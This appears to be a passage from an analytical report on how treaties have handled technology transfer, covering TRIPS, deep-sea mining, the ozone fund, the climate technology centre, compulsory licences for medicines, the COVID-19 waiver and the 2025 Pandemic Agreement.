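Jacques Gorlin, the American companies' adviser, told the political scientist Susan Sell that the companies got 95% of what they wanted from TRIPS. The economist Phillip McCalman calculated in 2001 that the new patent standards would transfer large sums to the United States and considerably reduce what developing countries, and Canada, gained from the trade round. The South Centre doubts that TRIPS resulted from a negotiation between equal partners. Some governments had their own reasons to strengthen patents. Mexico did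 so in 1991, three years before TRIPS, to attract investment, but it was also seeking a free-trade agreement with the United States, so access to the American market mattered there too.

The last part of the leverage was enforcement. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. At the WTO, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, opposed it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could raise tariffs on its goods. In 1996 the United States brought a case against India over India's failure to set up a proper system for receiving patent applications for medicines and farm chemicals. India lost and changed its law in 1999. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing government can stall by appealing.

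### What TRIPS says about technology

TRIPS requires patents of at least twenty years in almost every field of technology. It went against most of what developing countries had sought in the Paris revision.

| Question | Article 5A of the Paris Convention | Developing countries' proposal | TRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can a government license an unworked patent? | Three years after grant, or four after the application if that is later | 30 months after grant | The Paris limits still apply |
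| Can the licence shut out the owner? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the government revoke the patent for non-working? | Only if a compulsory licence has not been enough | Yes, after five years | The Paris limits still apply, and a court must be able to review the decision |
| Do imports count as working? | Each country decides | No | Patent rights must not depend on whether products are imported or made locally |

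Lawyers disagree about whether the rule on imports forbids compulsory licences for non-working altogether. The United States challenged a Brazilian law on this point in 2000 but dropped the case the next year, so no WTO panel has decided the question.

Article 7 of TRIPS states that intellectual property "should contribute" to innovation and to the "transfer and dissemination of technology". Article 8 allows governments to protect public health and to act against practices that "adversely affect the international transfer of technology", a phrase also found in the draft code. Any such measure must be consistent with the rest of TRIPS. The two articles can influence how a panel interprets the other rules, but neither requires anyone to transfer technology.

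Article 31 of TRIPS sets the terms for compulsory licences. A government must consider each case separately, and the applicant must normally first have tried to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms. A government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The owner must receive adequate payment and be able to challenge the decision. Production under the licence must mainly supply the domestic market. This is a problem for countries with no factories of their own, and it later became the main issue in the dispute over medicines.

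Article 40 lets governments act against licence terms that abuse intellectual property and harm competition. This is the test Group B had wanted in the code. The article's three examples are exclusive grant-backs, bans on challenging a patent, and requirements that a buyer take a package of licences. The Kenyan official in the pump example could therefore strike out the grant-back if it harmed competition in the pump market, but not merely because it was bad for Kenya's development.

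Only Article 66.2 of TRIPS creates a firm duty to promote technology transfer. Developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage transfer to the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, so that they can build "a sound and viable technological base". Like Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it sets no amount and no deadline. JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) calls the duty binding but hard to enforce, because the wording is broad and private owners hold most of the rights. Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the article requires only incentives. A government cannot hand over a company's process, but it can offer the company a tax break for teaching it.

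### What governments reported under Article 66.2

For the first few years, hardly anyone checked compliance. Haiti asked for information in 1998, a few reports followed, and in 2003 the WTO's TRIPS Council told developed countries to report every year.

Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs*, reviewed all 56 reports that 21 countries and the European Communities submitted from 1999 to 2007. The reports described 292 programmes, of which only 90 specifically targeted least developed WTO members. Only 64 of those 90 involved technology transfer, or 22% of all 292 programmes.

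She had applied a generous definition of technology transfer that included scholarships and even support for primary education. Some of the other entries were still hard to connect with Article 66.2. Spain listed a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, a region where she found no least developed countries. Australia counted about $300 million of aid for better governance. Ireland stated that it was not involved in technology transfer. Only Sweden claimed that a programme existed because of the article.

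The 22% is a share of programmes, not of money or technology, so a large training scheme counts the same as a small one. Moon could not add up the spending because half the entries gave no figure. She also could not tell whether the 64 programmes would have existed anyway as ordinary foreign aid. Governments wrote these reports to show that they had complied, so if anything the figures overstate what they did. Moon updated the analysis in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011) and found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual.

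The LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed countries at the WTO, complained that the reports still did not make clear what the incentives were or whether they led to any transfer. The reports for 2003 to 2016 show that governments did not agree on what "incentives" and "technology transfer" meant. Van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023), in a WTO staff paper, call such provisions essential to the balance the TRIPS negotiators tried to strike. The wording of Article 66.2 has not changed since 1994.

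No least developed country has brought a case under it. This is only weak evidence that they are satisfied, since such countries have brought just one WTO case of any kind, a complaint by Bangladesh about Indian duties on batteries. A country such as Malawi would have to prove that another government's incentives were inadequate, and there is no agreed measure of adequacy. If it won, its main sanction would be to raise tariffs on a small volume of imports that it needs.

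The least developed countries can postpone most of their TRIPS obligations until July 2034, although many grant patents anyway, including the members of French-speaking Africa's regional patent office.

### Do stronger patents bring more technology?

Supporters of TRIPS argued that the agreement did not need a separate duty to transfer technology, because companies would bring more technology to countries that protected their patents. *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Branstetter, Fisman and Foley, 2006) is the best-known evidence for this. It uses data on the foreign subsidiaries of American multinationals in sixteen countries that strengthened their patent laws in the 1980s and 1990s, including Brazil, China, Mexico and Japan. After the reforms, subsidiaries paid their parent companies more in royalties and spent more on research. The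 increases were concentrated among subsidiaries of companies that had relied heavily on patents before the reforms, and those subsidiaries' royalty payments rose by more than 30%.

That comparison is the study's main strength. If the countries had just become better places to do business, companies that cared little about patents should have gained as much. Some doubt remains, because Mexico strengthened its patents and abolished its technology registry in the same 1991 law, and companies with valuable patents had the most to gain from being free to charge royalties. The rise in research spending is more convincing, because a change in accounting would not lead companies to do more research.

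Royalty figures also exclude technology that spreads without payment. Suppose three local firms copy a foreign process for making dye. A new patent law stops them, and the foreign company's subsidiary starts using the process and paying its parent $1 million a year in royalties. Measured technology transfer rises, although fewer local firms know how to make the dye.

Pamela Smith found in 2001 that stronger patents increased American companies' licensing and their subsidiaries' sales abroad, particularly in countries that were good at imitation. A patent helps an owner only where somebody could otherwise copy the product. In a country with no chemical engineers, the owner of the dye process has no copying to fear and probably nobody to license it to, so a patent changes little.

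More technology transfer from abroad does not necessarily lead to more invention at home. Josh Lerner studied changes in patent policy in sixty countries over 150 years and found that stronger protection did little to raise patent applications by a country's own residents. Rod Falvey, Neil Foster and David Greenaway compared 79 countries and found that stronger protection was associated with faster growth in the richest and poorest countries, but not in those in between. They suggested that middle-income countries gained from imports and investment but lost opportunities to imitate, while the poorest had been doing little imitation anyway. The result for the poorest countries does not fit well with the idea that patents hardly matter there. Other differences between countries can also easily distort comparisons of national growth rates.

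According to IP-Watch's *Panel Policy Answers Needed to Boost Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2008), the economist Dominique Foray said that foreign investment and absorptive capacity strengthen each other. He saw a widening gap between the middle-income countries where this was happening and the low-income countries where it was not. A patent law can help a middle-income country get better technology from foreign owners, but it does not train the engineers that low-income countries lack.

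South Korea did not grant product patents on chemicals and medicines until 1987, after its companies had spent decades learning by imitation. TRIPS closed that route to most countries that industrialized later. The least developed countries can still use it until 2034, but few have the factories or engineers to do so.

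## Technology clauses in the seabed, ozone and climate treaties, from 1982

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contained what was probably the strictest technology-transfer duty in any treaty. It would have made deep-sea mining companies sell their technology to a competitor run by an international body, but governments gave it up in July 1994, three months after signing TRIPS. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer instead paid developing countries to change their technology. The 1992 climate convention made a similar promise, but the technology centre later set up under it has had far less money.

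### A duty on seabed miners

In the 1970s mining companies hoped to profit from nodules, lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the deep ocean floor. The nodules were outside any country's waters, and the UN General Assembly had declared them the common heritage of mankind in 1970. Only a few companies and research institutes in industrialized countries seemed able to collect them. *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995) explains that developing countries wanted to take part in the mining as well as share the profits.

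The Convention therefore required a company that wanted a site to survey an area big enough for two mines. The new International Seabed Authority would reserve one half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The reserved half was useless to anyone who could not mine it, so the negotiators added a duty to share technology.

Annex III, Article 5 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required every seabed mining contract to include a duty to share technology. If the Enterprise, the International Seabed Authority's mining arm, found that it could not buy suitable technology on the open market, the miner had to license its own to the Enterprise "on fair and reasonable commercial terms". The definition of technology included manuals, training and technical advice, so the duty covered the know-how that a compulsory patent licence leaves out.

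The article also covered technology that a miner obtained from another company. For example, an American company could not use a Japanese firm's pump on its site, if the pump was not generally on sale, unless the Japanese firm gave written assurance that it would also license the pump to the Enterprise.

If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could go to binding arbitration. A miner whose offer was too high had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could fine it or end its contract. A developing country could make the same demands as the Enterprise, but only for a reserved site and only if the Enterprise had not already made them of that miner. The duty to share technology would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

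In 1976 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, offered to accept provisions on technology as part of a deal that guaranteed access for private companies. The next Republican administration, Reagan's, rejected them. A statement in the Reagan Library (1982) lists six aims for the final talks, and part of the last is a treaty without "mandatory transfer of private technology". The other aims included guaranteed access to minerals, more American influence over decisions, and no monopoly for the Enterprise, so dropping Article 5 alone would not have satisfied Washington.

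Despite its mild commercial wording, Article 5 met a strong objection, because it would have required a miner to equip a direct competitor and let that competitor decide whether the open market had failed. In April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against, and most industrialized countries then stayed out.

By 1993 the Convention had enough ratifications to take effect, nearly all of them from developing countries. These countries faced running a seabed authority without the countries that had the mining companies and most of the money. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) resolved this largely on the industrialized countries' terms. It states that Article 5 "shall not apply", and the Enterprise and developing countries must instead seek technology on the open market or through joint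 ventures. If they cannot get it that way, the Authority may ask miners and their governments to help, and governments promise to cooperate.

According to Stoll, industrialized countries had made this change a condition of joining. He adds that mining had become less attractive and that the technology was by then thought to be available to buy. Developing countries therefore gave up a right that had lost much of its value and that nobody had used, since commercial mining had not begun.

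The General Assembly approved the new agreement by 121 votes to none, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In its *Submittal Letter* (1994), the US State Department told President Clinton that the agreement removed the obstacles to American acceptance. But the Senate never consented, and in 2025 the United States moved to license mining in international waters under its own law.

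### Paying factories to stop using CFCs

CFCs are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later decisions required them to stop completely by 1996 (DeSombre, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, 2000). Developing countries that used only small amounts got about ten more years.

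China and India stayed out at first. They wanted money and access to the substitutes as well as extra time. In June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Protocol's technology clause is not much firmer than those in other treaties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* asks governments to take "every practicable step" to ensure that substitutes reach developing countries under "fair and most favourable conditions". The Protocol's financial commitment was firmer. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), which the UN's environment agency prepared for the June meeting, already proposed that the fund cover "all agreed incremental costs".

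An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying with the treaty, compared with carrying on as before. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, and dearer raw materials for a limited period. It also requires officials to take savings into account. In simplified form:

grant = equipment + patent fees + training + (extra running costs − savings) × years of transition

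Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year with CFCs and switches to other gases, and the Fund agrees to a two-year transition.

| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Equipment for foaming and for filling with gas | 1,200,000 |
| Designs and patent fees | 100,000 |
| Retraining | 50,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, at $2.00 a refrigerator for two years | 400,000 |
| Less waste, at $0.50 a refrigerator for two years | −100,000 |
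| Incremental cost | 1,650,000 |

If the factory had used 120 tonnes of CFCs a year, the Fund would pay $13,750 for each tonne eliminated, a price that officials could compare with other projects. After two years the owner would pay the remaining extra cost of $150,000 a year. The Fund does not pay for the share of a factory owned by a company from a rich country. If such a company owned a fifth of this one, the grant would fall to $1.32 million.

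Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves the spending. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme from the UN agencies and the World Bank because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. DeSombre also notes that much of the money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries, which gave those companies a reason to support the treaty.

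By 2025, governments had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, and the Fund had disbursed $3.90 billion, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*. The report lists 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances phased out, weighted by the damage each does, or about $7,600 disbursed per tonne. Most of the money went to countries that used large amounts of these substances, and only about 8% of approved funds went to countries that used small amounts, a group that includes many of the poorest.

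Some of these factories would have changed anyway as rich countries stopped making CFC equipment, so the Fund was not responsible for the whole reduction. Smuggling also undermined the early cuts. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of contraband. But the treaty's members have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count, and they probably could not have done so without the developing countries.

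The Fund now also helps countries cut HFCs, substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In November 2026 its members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The leftover money lends some support to the complaint in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the Fund was underspending. Donors risk little by giving less than they promised. In the late 1990s Duval, writing in an American law journal, still treated it as an open question whether failing to pay broke the Protocol at all.

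### Who could make the substitutes

Refrigerator makers could comply with the ozone treaty by buying a new gas, but companies that produced CFCs needed to learn how to make the replacements, which was much harder to arrange. UNCTAD published case studies on India and South Korea, where chemical companies wanted to make HFC-134a, the main new gas for refrigerators and car air conditioners.

Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade specialist, reported that a foreign supplier quoted one Indian company $25 million for the technology, several times what Indian producers thought reasonable. The company could instead give the supplier a majority stake in a joint venture or accept limits on exports. Decision 24 had tried to forbid much the same terms. South Korean companies also complained that patent owners would not license to them, and a state research institute in Seoul worked on its own substitutes.

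In *The gas game*, the Indian magazine Down To Earth blames the Fund as well as the patent holders, because the Fund "did not agree to pay for royalty and patent cost". Patents and royalties are on the official list of eligible costs, but the Fund could still have refused, because its committee decides what to pay in each case and must choose the most cost-effective option. A $25 million fee would have been difficult to justify if the country could import the gas. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, wanted estimates of the Fund's needs to keep allowing for licence fees.

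CEEW, an Indian think tank, argues that patents have not historically stopped developing countries from producing such chemicals, because many patents expire during the extra years these countries get. Waiting for patents to expire works for a government that only has to meet a deadline, but it works less well for a company that wants to export a new gas while it is still scarce and profitable. India eventually made HFC-134a. SRF, a large Indian chemical maker, says in *Fluorochemicals Business* that it developed the technology in-house. This required chemists and money that most developing countries' firms did not have.

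The dispute has since moved to HFOs, the gases replacing HFCs. Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other* counts 107 Indian patent filings by companies such as Honeywell, DuPont and Arkema, peaking between 2008 and 2010. Some of these patents cover uses of a gas, so an Indian company that invented its own way to make the gas might still be unable to sell it for air conditioners. Indian patents last twenty years from filing, and India does not have to start reducing its HFCs until 2032, so patents filed in the peak years will have expired by then. CEEW's argument may then hold again, unless later patents cover the same uses.

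### The climate convention's technology centre

The climate convention's commitment on technology closely resembles the ozone treaty's. Developed countries must take "all practicable steps" to encourage the transfer of environmentally sound technology and, where appropriate, to help pay for it. For almost two decades, this commitment mainly produced expert groups, national studies of what countries needed, and small pilot programmes.

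In Cancún in 2010, governments set up the Technology Mechanism, made up of a committee that advises on policy and the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps individual countries. The UN Environment Programme hosts the centre in Copenhagen, where it began work around the end of 2013. Some developing countries had wanted exemptions from patents on climate technology, but the Cancún decision does not mention patents.

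A government applies for the centre's help through an official it has appointed. The centre then pays an expert organisation, often a member of its network, normally up to $250,000 to do the work. The money might pay for a plan for efficient street lighting or a study of where to drill for geothermal heat, but it would not pay for the lamps, the drilling rig or a licence to make them.

The centre was originally meant to spend about $100 million in its first five years. It depended on voluntary contributions, and its budgets have mostly been around $10 million a year, compared with average pledges of nearly $150 million to the Multilateral Fund. By the early 2020s the centre had taken on some 300 requests from about a hundred countries. Independent reviews in 2017 and 2021 found that countries valued the help, but that the centre had too little money and could not predict how much it would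 get.

The results of this help are harder to judge, because a completed study counts as a finished project whether or not anyone builds what it recommends. The ozone fund, by contrast, can check whether a factory still uses CFCs. Some proposals to share AI nevertheless use the centre as a model.

The UN's climate chief, Stiell (2026), said in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the 2026 climate conference in Antalya "strengthened institutional arrangements for climate technology development and transfer". Governments there could not agree on the broader political decision the hosts had proposed.

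### Why the ozone treaty did better

The main CFC producers could profit from the move away from CFCs, while seabed miners had nothing comparable to gain from equipping the Enterprise. DuPont and an American industry association backed international limits once stricter American rules looked inevitable, because they did not want foreign competitors to escape similar costs. Falkner (2005) adds that the industries that used CFCs became more important once countries began carrying out the treaty. People often credit the ozone treaty's success to the small number of companies involved, but only a few consortia could mine the seabed, and this made it easier for them to resist.

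Having few producers helped governments to ban CFCs, but it can make technology harder to get, as India found with HFC-134a. In 2007 the American lawyer John Barton examined solar, wind and biofuel technology and concluded that patents were seldom a serious barrier for developing countries, because many companies competed to sell it. A country that wants to buy technology is probably better off with many sellers.

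Substitutes for CFCs were largely unavailable in 1987, despite claims to the contrary. DuPont had stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies were unlikely to develop them unless customers had to buy them. In GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, an international panel of climate scientists likewise found that governments agreed on the first cuts before adequate substitutes were on the market.

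The quick arrival of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals was what mattered. Renewable energy took much longer to become competitive, but Stiell reports that over 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil-fuel alternatives. The technology centre had little to do with this, as solar panels became cheap mainly through subsidies in rich countries and mass production in China. Seabed mining technology became available on the open market, which made the duty to transfer it less necessary before anyone had used that duty.

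The ozone treaty also penalized countries that did not join by requiring members to stop trading CFCs with them. According to the WTO, India's export rules for these chemicals still depend on whether the buyer's country has joined. The climate convention has no such penalty. The European Union's carbon charge on imports, which took full effect in 2026, depends on how a product was made, not on whether its country belongs to a treaty.

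The Law of the Sea had the opposite problem, because countries that didn't join kept many of its benefits. The United States regarded the Convention's navigation rules as customary law that it could rely on without joining, and it had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. Developing countries could not keep an American company away from the seabed nodules. They were stronger near their own coasts, where a state can refuse access to foreign fishing fleets, and the Convention lets it ask for training and fishing technology in return for letting them in.

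Donors' self-interest cannot by itself explain the ozone result. Trade restrictions alone might not have brought China and India into the ozone treaty, because both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. Their growing production could have cancelled out much of what rich countries achieved, so donors were paying to protect their own populations from ultraviolet light. Industrialized countries had no similar need for the Enterprise to succeed. They need developing countries to cut greenhouse gases at least as much as they needed them to give up CFCs, but the climate centre has remained small.

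The ozone and climate cases differ more clearly in cost. Donors to the ozone fund paid to replace a limited group of chemicals in factories that officials could list, and each grant ended when the factory had changed over. The climate convention also promises money for "agreed full incremental costs", but greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, vehicles and buildings. The incremental cost also depends on what a country would otherwise have built. If a solar plant is cheaper over its lifetime than a coal plant, its incremental cost is negative, so the formula gives no grant. The country may still be unable to build it, because most of the cost of solar power comes at the start and poor countries pay high interest on loans.

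## Medicines, vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement, 2001 to 2026

The TRIPS limit on exporting goods made under a compulsory licence mattered most to countries with no drug factories. Since 2001 governments have tried new trade rules, voluntary licences, a scheme for buying vaccines and a treaty adopted in 2025. Under that treaty, poorer countries would have samples of new viruses to trade, which vaccine makers in richer countries want quickly.

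### Exporting medicines under a compulsory licence

In the late 1990s, new drug combinations turned HIV into a manageable illness for people who could afford them. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, according to *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010). In 2001 the Indian company Cipla was able to offer copies for about $350 a year because India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves.

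In November 2001, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health, as quoted in the MSF Access Campaign's *The Doha Declaration gives primacy to public health*. Weber and Mills think the United States had weakened its own case weeks earlier by threatening to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic after a handful of anthrax attacks. The ministers did not settle how to supply medicines to countries without drug factories. In August 2003, WTO members created a special system for exports to those countries, which became a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017.

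Under this system, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is a least developed country, it must also show that it cannot make the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the importing country issues a compulsory licence. The exporting country issues its own licence for that order and pays the patent owner a royalty. The manufacturer must make its product look different from the original and post details of each shipment online.

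Rwanda and Canada are the only countries to have completed the process. In July 2007 Rwanda gave notice that it would import an HIV drug from the Canadian company Apotex, and two months later Canada licensed the nine patented inventions involved (Hestermeyer 2007, *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda*). Apotex shipped about 7 million tablets in September 2008. It sent a second shipment a year later, according to Canada's account to the WTO, which Knowledge Ecology International published. Apotex had halved its price to about 20 US cents a tablet to win the contract, so the whole order was worth only about $3 million.

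Legal scholars disagree about why nobody repeated this. Weber and Mills consider fear of retaliation the main reason. After Thailand licensed an HIV drug owned by Abbott Laboratories, Abbott refused to launch several newer drugs there, and the United States put Thailand on its priority watch list for intellectual property. *TRIPS Flexibilities and Access to Medicines* (2022) also mentions political pressure, but adds that many countries lack a workable law for licensing exports. A third reason is that the system was often unnecessary. India did not have to grant patents on medicines until 2005, so its companies could already export most of the older HIV drugs without a licence.

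That third reason makes the system's record up to about 2010 look less bad, but it applies less and less as newer drugs are patented in India. The WTO received no notifications under the system in 2025. In February 2026, the South Centre urged WTO members to investigate why the system goes unused before routinely extending the deadline for accepting it.

### A pool of voluntary licences

The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health-funding agency Unitaid set up in 2010, negotiates licences with patent owners rather than confronting them. It then offers the same terms to any qualified manufacturer of generics, which are copies of other companies' drugs. An Indian manufacturer can therefore plan to sell to about ninety countries at once, whereas Apotex's licence covered one order for Rwanda.

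The pool's best-known licence, issued in 2014, covers dolutegravir, an HIV drug that American regulators had approved less than a year earlier. By 2017 manufacturers were offering a three-drug pill containing dolutegravir for about $75 a year, and by 2023 the price was below $45. In 2017 Sandeep Juneja, who worked for the pool, and colleagues projected that its HIV licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028, though they had an interest in the result. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, economists with no such interest, found that adding a patent to the pool led to a large and immediate increase in licensing but a much smaller increase in sales. Many companies took a licence for dozens of countries and then sold in only a few.

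The owners agree to this partly because they give up little. The poorest countries bring them hardly any profit, and the licences usually leave out larger middle-income markets. Colombia was outside the dolutegravir licence, so it issued a compulsory licence in 2024. The pool also benefited because a competent chemist can usually work out how to make a pill from the patent and the pill itself, so permission is most of what a generic company needs.

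### What the COVID-19 waiver became

On 2 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had finished its trials, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend large parts of TRIPS for the pandemic. More than sixty countries eventually sponsored the proposal. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed it. The United States supported a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines.

| | The proposal of October 2020 | The decision of 17 June 2022 |
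|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything for preventing, containing or treating COVID-19 | Vaccines only |
| Rights affected | Patents, industrial designs, copyright and trade secrets | Patents, with a clarification about clinical trial data |
| Who could use it | Every WTO member | Developing countries, though those already able to make the vaccines were encouraged to opt out |
| How long | Until most of the world's population was immune | Five years, to 17 June 2027 |
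| Main effect | Governments need not protect these rights at all | Governments can license a patent more simply and export freely what is made under the licence |

Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025) observes that the decision mainly repeated rights governments already had. Removing the export limit was a real change, but it came when the world had more vaccine than it could use. Members were supposed to decide within six months whether to include treatments and tests, but never did. No government reported using the decision to the WTO in 2025, and none is known to have used it earlier.

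Bolivia had meanwhile tried the older export system. In May 2021 it gave notice that it wanted to import vaccines (Monicken, 2021, *Bolivia invokes compulsory license for COVID-19 vaccines under TRIPS*). A small Canadian company, Biolyse, hoped to make 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for Bolivia. Canada never added the vaccine to the list of products that its law allowed companies to export under that system, so Biolyse could not apply for the licence it needed.

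### Patents or know-how?

Opponents of the waiver argued that patents were not holding back vaccine production. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in May 2021 that his company's vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries, and that inexperienced producers would compete for them. Supporters replied that capable factories in developing countries were ready to help, but that vaccine companies would not teach them how to make the vaccines. In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up a pool for sharing COVID-19 technology, but the leading vaccine manufacturers ignored it.

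In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents while the pandemic lasted. Its vaccine was one of the first two to use mRNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. No other company brought out a copy. This is fairly strong evidence that patents were not the only obstacle to copying the vaccine, though other firms owned patents on the fatty particles that carry the mRNA, and investors could not know when Moderna would consider the pandemic over.

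Production spread much faster where the vaccine's owner helped. The Swiss manufacturer Lonza was making Moderna's active ingredient within months of signing a contract, and the Serum Institute of India had made over a billion doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine by the end of 2021. Both manufacturers already had experienced staff and large factories. The vaccines' owners gave them permission as well as instruction, and could have refused either, so their success does not show that patents were irrelevant.

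Even the full waiver would not have required companies to teach others how to make their products. By suspending trade-secret rules, it might have let governments publish the production files that companies submit to regulators, which would have helped skilled manufacturers considerably. The 2022 decision did not cover trade secrets, and it relaxed patent rules only for vaccines, the hardest products to copy. It left out treatments, although Medicines Law & Policy points out that compulsory licences would have been much better suited to them.

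### Copying a vaccine in Cape Town

In June 2021 WHO chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach the method to manufacturers in other developing countries. Moderna and Pfizer declined to help. Afrigen's scientists and colleagues at the University of the Witwatersrand worked from published information, and by early 2022 they had made a laboratory batch of a vaccine modelled on Moderna's.

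They had done this in well under a year, without the owner's help and without a lawsuit. But making millions of identical doses in a factory is much harder than making a few litres in a laboratory, and a copy made without the owner's data needs its own trials. Afrigen had hoped to begin human trials in late 2022, but had not started them when demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed. The programme passed its methods to about fifteen partners and turned to other diseases, including tuberculosis. No vaccine from the programme had reached the market by the end of 2025.

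Both sides of the waiver dispute can cite this result. The lack of know-how delayed the programme, as the companies had predicted, but the programme lacked it because they had refused to share it. With Moderna's engineers on site, Afrigen might have moved nearly as fast as Lonza. Pilot projects also cost little compared with vaccines for a continent, and the programme may still prove useful in a later outbreak.

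In March 2022 Aspen, another South African company, obtained a licence to make and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand across Africa. It had the know-how and a modern factory but received no orders. *From necessity to flexibility*, an account of the waiver talks, also notes that new factories were struggling to attract customers. Governments that want vaccine production in Africa for the next pandemic will have to buy African-made vaccines between pandemics, probably at higher prices than Indian factories charge.

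### What COVAX delivered

COVAX, which WHO ran with two international vaccine organisations, was meant to supply poorer countries with vaccine doses, whoever made them. Countries would buy doses together, and donors would pay for those going to the poorest countries. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. At the end of October 2021, according to figures that Medicines Law & Policy quotes from WHO's director-general and other leaders, high-income countries had given 133 doses for every 100 people and low-income countries had given four. Rich governments had signed their own contracts before COVAX had much money. COVAX relied heavily on India's Serum Institute, but India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 to deal with a severe wave of infections at home. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered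 nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, about two years later than planned.

That was still an enormous operation and very probably saved millions of lives. But it transferred no technology, and the countries that received the doses depended on foreign suppliers as much afterwards as before.

### "As mutually agreed"

Negotiations on a pandemic treaty began in February 2022. By April 2025 governments had agreed on nearly everything except Article 11, which covers technology transfer. The Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final 24-hour session in Geneva that ended on a Saturday morning without agreement on the article.

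The European Union, with Germany pressing hardest, wanted to define technology transfer as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". Developing countries feared that this would undermine their existing right to issue compulsory licences. Four days later, negotiators reached a compromise that dropped the word "voluntary". The treaty adds "as mutually agreed" wherever it mentions technology transfer, and a footnote in the text adopted by WHO (2025) defines this phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". The footnote also protects countries' rights under other agreements.

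"Willingly undertaken" seems to differ little from "voluntary". Developing countries gained the second half of the footnote, which keeps compulsory licences available. They had also wanted a way to compel companies to share trade secrets across borders, but did not get one. According to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the outcome, spreading production will be difficult without guaranteed commitments on technology transfer.

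Article 11 (World and Japan Database, 2025) commits governments to "promote and otherwise facilitate or incentivize" technology transfer. They should make licences for technology they own more widely available, and encourage companies to charge reasonable royalties or none during a pandemic. They must also respect one another's lawful use of compulsory licences, a duty that might have protected Thailand. But the United States, which had put Thailand on its list, had left the negotiations.

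Article 9 may contain the most useful provision. It requires governments to adopt policies on attaching conditions to the research they fund, and those conditions can include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A government has power over a company when it pays for the company's research. The American government had that power over Moderna in 2020 and did not use it to require technology transfer.

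### Virus samples for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians probably could not have afforded. Four years of negotiation produced a framework covering flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that want samples sign contracts with WHO and typically promise WHO about a tenth of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. The industry also pays $28 million a year. There has been no flu pandemic since, so nobody knows whether manufacturers would keep their promises.

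Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices.

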